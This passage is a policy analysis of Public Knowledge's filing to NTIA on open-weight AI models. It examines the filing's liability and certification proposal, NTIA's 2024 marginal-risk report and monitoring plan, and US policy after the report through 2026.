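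Kapoor and colleagues had found that developers and users of open models lacked settled norms about who was responsible for safety. Public Knowledge's division of responsibility is a sensible start, but its liability proposal does not consistently follow that division.

### The liability proposal

Under American law, software developers generally face less liability than makers of most consumer products. A power tool maker can be strictly liable for a defect, meaning it is legally responsible for the harm even if nobody proves it was careless, and it generally cannot avoid this by printing a disclaimer on the box. Courts have usually let software developers disclaim liability in their licences, and both Microsoft Windows and free software come with broad disclaimers.

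Public Knowledge argued that AI developers should meet a higher standard than this because AI increasingly controls physical products and informs serious decisions. Its examples were a self-driving car that crashes and a diagnostic system that recommends the wrong treatment. It said liability would give the people best placed to prevent such accidents a reason to do so.

The filing describes a safe harbor that would give developers of open models lighter legal treatment if their models passed a safety test before release. Developers whose models were certified this way would have met their duty of care and would face roughly the lenient rules that apply to ordinary software. Certification would be voluntary, but developers who declined it would be "strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harms their products might cause". Garcia and colleagues cite a 2015 article by the legal scholar Matthew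 Scherer as one source for the idea.

Suppose a three-person company fine-tunes a downloaded model to warn pharmacists about dangerous drug combinations, then publishes the new weights. A pharmacy installs the model, which misses a combination, and a patient falls seriously ill.

If the company had its model certified, it can show that it met its duty of care, and the disclaimer in its licence will probably protect it. The patient may still have a claim against the pharmacy, which was supposed to check the model before using it. If the company skipped certification, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. A missed combination is an obviously foreseeable harm for such a product, so the company is liable even if it tested the model thoroughly and gave it away for free, and one judgment could put it out of business.

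The company's choice depends on the price of a certificate, and Public Knowledge gives no figure. It also does not say who would run the tests, what a model would have to do to pass, or how open a model must be to qualify. A large developer can spread the cost of a test over millions of users, or skip the test and pay for the occasional lawsuit. The three-person company may not be able to afford either, and a hobbyist who earns nothing from a model has a strong reason not to release it. The joint letter had warned that licensing under export controls could disproportionately harm small firms. An expensive certificate could do the same, which would undermine Public Knowledge's hope that open models will let new competitors in.

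Tse and colleagues recommend testing what a skilled attacker could turn an open-weight model into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. That takes specialists, computing power and full access to the model. A quick check of the version on the developer's website would cost less, but it might not be worth much because it would miss the main danger, that an attacker could modify the model.

Another problem arises if the pharmacy fine-tunes the certified model on its own records and this causes the error. If the certificate still applies, it covers a model that nobody has tested, but if it lapses, everyone who adapts a model needs a new one, which would burden the kind of small-scale adaptation that Public Knowledge wanted to encourage. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. MIRI had told NTIA that even if testers could establish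 that a model lacked a dangerous ability, fine-tuning would probably remove that guarantee.

As a partial solution for developers, Tse and colleagues suggest re-testing only the parts of a model affected by a material change. A certification scheme could extend this to people who modify other developers' models, but someone would have to define a material change and find out when one had happened. Public Knowledge expected certificates to need periodic renewal, as part of a culture of continuous monitoring, and pointed to how regulators track medicines after approval. A drug company can stop selling a medicine that turns out to be harmful, but thousands of people could keep using their downloaded copies of an open model after its developer lost the certificate.

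Strict liability is also hard to reconcile with the principle of pursuing bad actors. Criminal misuse of a capable model is foreseeable, so an uncertified developer might have to pay damages for someone else's crime. Garcia and colleagues argue elsewhere in the filing that making developers responsible for such misuse is sometimes not viable, but they do not say which rule would take precedence.

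The best reply to these objections is the filing's own principle that responsibility should depend on a developer's resources, the risks of its product and its degree of openness. Certification could follow this principle by offering free or subsidised tests to small developers and using a short checklist for low-risk models. Tse and colleagues offer a similar scale, with lighter checks for models well below the frontier and the most intensive checks for those that surpass the best closed models. Most small developers would probably qualify for the lighter checks. The pharmacy model, for example, might need only a test of its drug warnings.

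That would remove much of the advantage for large firms, but not in every case. A three-person company that adapts a leading open model for security work would call for a light test because it has few resources, but a demanding one because its product is risky. Garcia and colleagues don't say which consideration should count for more.

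## What NTIA accepted, qualified and left out

NTIA published its advice to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but also did not show that restrictions would never be appropriate. Public Knowledge got the outcome it wanted, but only provisionally.

NTIA considered three approaches: restricting the weights of certain models, monitoring the field and preparing to act, or leaving open models alone and perhaps promoting them. It chose monitoring. It argued that researchers and regulators learn a great deal from open models, so a ban would cut off the evidence needed to decide whether a ban made sense. It rejected a purely hands-off policy because officials would understand new risks less well and have fewer ways to respond.

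This put NTIA closer to Public Knowledge than to MIRI. While the evidence was missing, developers could go on releasing weights.

### Three conditions for a marginal risk

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met all of these conditions:

1. Its size differs between dual-use foundation models with open weights and those with closed weights.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
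3. It comes from models that developers have yet to release, over and above the models people can already download.

Suppose a developer wants to release a large model that can write convincing phishing emails. If closed models will write equally good ones for anyone, the release adds no marginal risk. The same is true if a small model can do it, or if a large model with the same ability has already been released, since blocking the new release would not take that ability away from anyone. NTIA thought the comparison with earlier releases mattered mainly for policies that restrict weights. It applied the whole test to benefits as well as risks.

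Garcia and colleagues had compared open models with closed ones and with existing technologies. NTIA's comparison is stricter, but its additions have drawbacks. Comparing models with earlier releases makes it easy to overlook small increases in risk that add up.

NTIA's advice did not cover the models behind the clearest marginal harm in its report, because they fell below the size limit. The agency found that open image models had increased the risk of child sexual abuse material, and of sexual images made without consent, compared with both closed models and older technology. One of its examples, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has only 860 million parameters. The executive order had set the limit, and NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from smaller models.

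NTIA was less certain about other dangers. It found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet, though future models might. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear and thought phishing and similar deception were the most likely near-term problem. It described expert assessments as mixed on disinformation, the one example that Public Knowledge worked through.

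NTIA declined to say whether the marginal risks of open models outweighed their benefits overall. Public Knowledge had been more confident, claiming that the risks of open models were generally only marginal.

### Collect, evaluate, act

Under NTIA's plan, the government would first gather evidence by standardising tests and audits, funding research, and keeping a list of specific risks. For each risk, officials would choose indicators to watch, thresholds that would prompt them to consider acting, and possible responses. They would then compare the indicators with the thresholds and intervene if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Interventions could range from banning a model's distribution to measures that don't restrict the weights, such as better spam filters or controls on dangerous materials.

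An appendix applies this to a person who uses a model to make a weapon. The two indicators are how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, officials should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and the supplier had to track purchases, officials could choose not to act.

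NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration and left the actual thresholds to specialists. It described a procedure for deciding but did not settle how much evidence would be enough, the main point on which Public Knowledge and MIRI disagreed.

The plan also required officials to act quickly. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it, when restrictions work best. The Center for AI Policy had told NTIA that this gap was about a year and a half, while the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Most later estimates, from Epoch AI, AISI and others, fall between three and ten months. In that time, officials would have to test the closed model, judge the danger, and find or obtain the legal power to act.

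NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. It also recognised that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release, since most research uses released models.

### Four citations

NTIA cites Public Knowledge's comment in four of its report's 286 endnotes.

NTIA states that commenters generally agreed with a marginal-risk approach and, in endnote 30, supports this with quotations from 17 comments, including those of Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and the US Chamber of Commerce. The sentence it quotes from Public Knowledge is from the filing's introduction and says that an understanding of marginal risks enriches the discussion.

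In endnote 166, NTIA quotes the filing's sentence about combining open weights with public computing power and commercially available data. Public Knowledge had offered this combination as a way to help new developers. NTIA uses the sentence to support the caveat that the benefits of open weights may vary with access to data, computing power and other resources.

In endnote 183, on competition against entrenched incumbents, NTIA cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Intel as direct support. It then adds Public Knowledge's passage on gatekeepers and patents after "Cf.", which in American legal writing marks a source that makes a different but comparable point. The weaker signal fits because the quoted passage is about open technologies in general and patents in particular.

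Endnote 254 cites the filing and two other comments for the view that the main benefits of openness would probably come from innovation and research.

None of this shows that Public Knowledge changed NTIA's mind. Stanford HAI also asked the agency to consider marginal risk, and NTIA quotes that comment in the same endnote. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy group, likewise urged an evidence-based approach and opposed restrictions. NTIA could have made each of the four points without Public Knowledge's comment, using the other sources it cites.

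Counting citations can also understate a group's part in a consultation. Three endnotes in NTIA's report cite the joint letter that Public Knowledge signed. NTIA also agreed with the filing that openness is a spectrum, but cited eight other commenters for this point. An idea that appeared in the filing, in few other comments, and then in the report would be better evidence of influence. The filing's most distinctive idea was its liability scheme, which NTIA did not recommend.

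### Competition

NTIA wrote in its executive summary that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers", but its chapter on competition makes a weaker claim.

NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* compares AI models to television programmes, which cost a lot to make and very little to copy. Markets for such goods tend to concentrate, because successful companies can pay for better products and drive out their rivals. NTIA estimated that Meta would spend more than $7 billion on one kind of chip in 2024. By comparison, the proposed National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, meant to serve researchers across the country, had a requested budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

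NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the market for the most advanced models. It was more hopeful about downstream markets, for much the same reasons as Public Knowledge. It added that no developer could cut off a startup's access to open weights because the startup had become a threat.

NTIA warned, however, that open weights could make a market look more competitive than it is. Many companies might sell AI products while a few still controlled most of the computing power and expertise. A large company might also give a model away so that others would build around it, then sell licences later. Developers of open models also generally cannot see how people use their models, so they miss feedback that would help improve them.

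The chapter is more convincing than the summary because it distinguishes markets where free access to a model removes the main obstacle from those where the obstacle is computing power. The Bell case supports a similar distinction. Public Knowledge can fairly claim NTIA's support on downstream products, but not for the broader hope that open weights will weaken the largest firms' dominance.

NTIA's list of the drawbacks of restricting weights is also narrower than the filing's argument. It includes less transparency, slower safety research, and investment and talent moving abroad. It leaves out the strengthening of incumbents, although the Center for Data Innovation had told the agency that restrictions would reduce competition. The software company Databricks had said much the same, and NTIA quotes it in an endnote to the list, but to support the point about research.

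The omission doesn't mean NTIA rejected the argument, which follows from its own chapter on competition. But an official who relied on the list when considering a restriction could easily overlook competition.

### Proposals that NTIA passed over or changed

NTIA did not recommend lighter liability for certified open models or strict liability for uncertified ones. Its closest proposal was for the government to decide which models need testing before developers release the weights, and to publish the results where possible. Like Public Knowledge's certification, this testing would happen before release, but passing would bring no legal protection. NTIA also listed a requirement to obtain a licence before release among possible future restrictions. That would be much harder on small developers than optional certification.

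The report also leaves out a central AI regulator. NTIA wanted agencies with the relevant expertise to watch the risks in their own fields and work together. It considered how regulation should apply to the different layers of AI technology to be beyond the report's scope. That limit partly explains why the regulator was left out, since a general AI regulator would cover far more than open weights. It is a weaker explanation of why the report doesn't address liability, because the president had asked for regulatory recommendations on the same models that the safe harbor would have covered.

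NTIA came closer to Public Knowledge's position on closed models, but for a different reason. Public Knowledge was mainly concerned with public accountability. NTIA recommended audits of certain closed models, compulsory where the law allowed, mainly because the best closed models show what open models will soon be able to do.

An audit's purpose affects what auditors would look for. An audit meant as an early warning would concentrate on dangerous abilities in the most advanced models, while one meant to hold companies to account might examine an older, weaker model that screens job applicants unfairly. NTIA had supported independent evaluations of high-risk systems in its March 2024 accountability report and referred back to that work in an endnote.

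The agency also partly shared Public Knowledge's doubts about the "dual-use foundation model" category. It kept the term, as the order required, but warned that any numerical limit would go out of date. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was too small to meet the definition, yet it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. NTIA suggested ten factors for officials to consider instead, including the training data and how many people use or are affected by a model.

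### Public Knowledge's response

Public Knowledge welcomed the report on the day it came out. Garcia called the recommendation to preserve openness "an important policy landmark" and said NTIA had correctly found that many arguments for restrictions lacked concrete evidence. He also praised the plan to monitor new developments and respond flexibly, noting that the group had recommended flexibility in its comments.

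In its statement, Public Knowledge said that the government should respond to new risks, but did not mention that NTIA had kept open the option of restricting weights, including by banning some releases. In its own announcement that day, NTIA (2024) advised against "immediately restricting" open weights and said that later action could include restrictions "if warranted".

Two smaller differences also favour the group's position. Public Knowledge listed competition among the things NTIA meant to preserve by not restricting weights, but the agency's main stated reason was the need to keep learning. Garcia also said that existing evidence did not support the marginal risks well, without mentioning the report's finding on sexual images. The press statement was short, but it left out the parts of the report that a government wanting restrictions would be most likely to use.

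### Federal policy after the report

NTIA's advice was not binding, and President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it less than six months later, in January 2025. That removed the basis for requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. NTIA had counted those reports among the steps already taken towards better evidence. The government could continue to leave weights unrestricted without further action, but it had to act if the monitoring that was supposed to accompany that policy was to continue.

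The Biden administration issued one rule on model weights. In January 2025, the Commerce Department announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted open ones. The Trump administration said in May that it would withdraw the rule.

The new administration also asked the public what an AI action plan should contain. In *Request for Information on the Development of an AI Action Plan*, Garcia (2025) repeated the case that open models help startups compete and let outsiders find flaws. He now presented openness as a route to American leadership, the administration's priority. He suggested tax breaks, grants or public recognition for companies that opened their models, even partly. He opposed any expansion of copyright that would make developers pay to train on protected works, arguing that licence fees would drive out small firms and non-profit groups.

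The 2024 filing gave public computing a single sentence, which NTIA quoted. In 2025 Garcia expanded on this subject more than any other, proposing public computing centres in national laboratories, universities and federal agencies, and smaller resources in schools and libraries. He wanted pilot schemes to extend access beyond researchers to entrepreneurs, small businesses and individuals. He also called for public datasets and for AI models that the government would build and own.

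He compared AI with the internet, which began with public money. Private companies then took over much of its physical infrastructure, leaving many Americans with slow, expensive broadband and little choice of provider. This is a better answer to concentrated computing power than anything in the 2024 filing, though it is also far more expensive.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, encouraged open models, arguing that startups could use them without depending on a closed provider and that the models could become global standards. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers. To widen access to computing power, it proposed improving the financial markets for it, so that startups and academics would not need long contracts with the largest cloud companies. It also proposed continued support for the national research resource and asked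 NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The new administration shared Public Knowledge's support for openness, but its plan relied much more on private computing than Garcia had wanted.

By July 2026 the debate in Washington had shifted to Chinese models, and officials were discussing the crackdown that prompted the industry's open letter. When NTIA wrote its report, many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. Even then, NTIA warned that American restrictions would leave the risks in place unless other countries able to build such models restricted them too. Chinese companies now make the best open models. Washington can stop American developers from releasing weights, or American businesses from using Chinese models, but it cannot stop a criminal abroad from downloading those models. A ban on using Chinese models would mainly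 affect law-abiding companies, including the startups that Public Knowledge hoped open weights would help.
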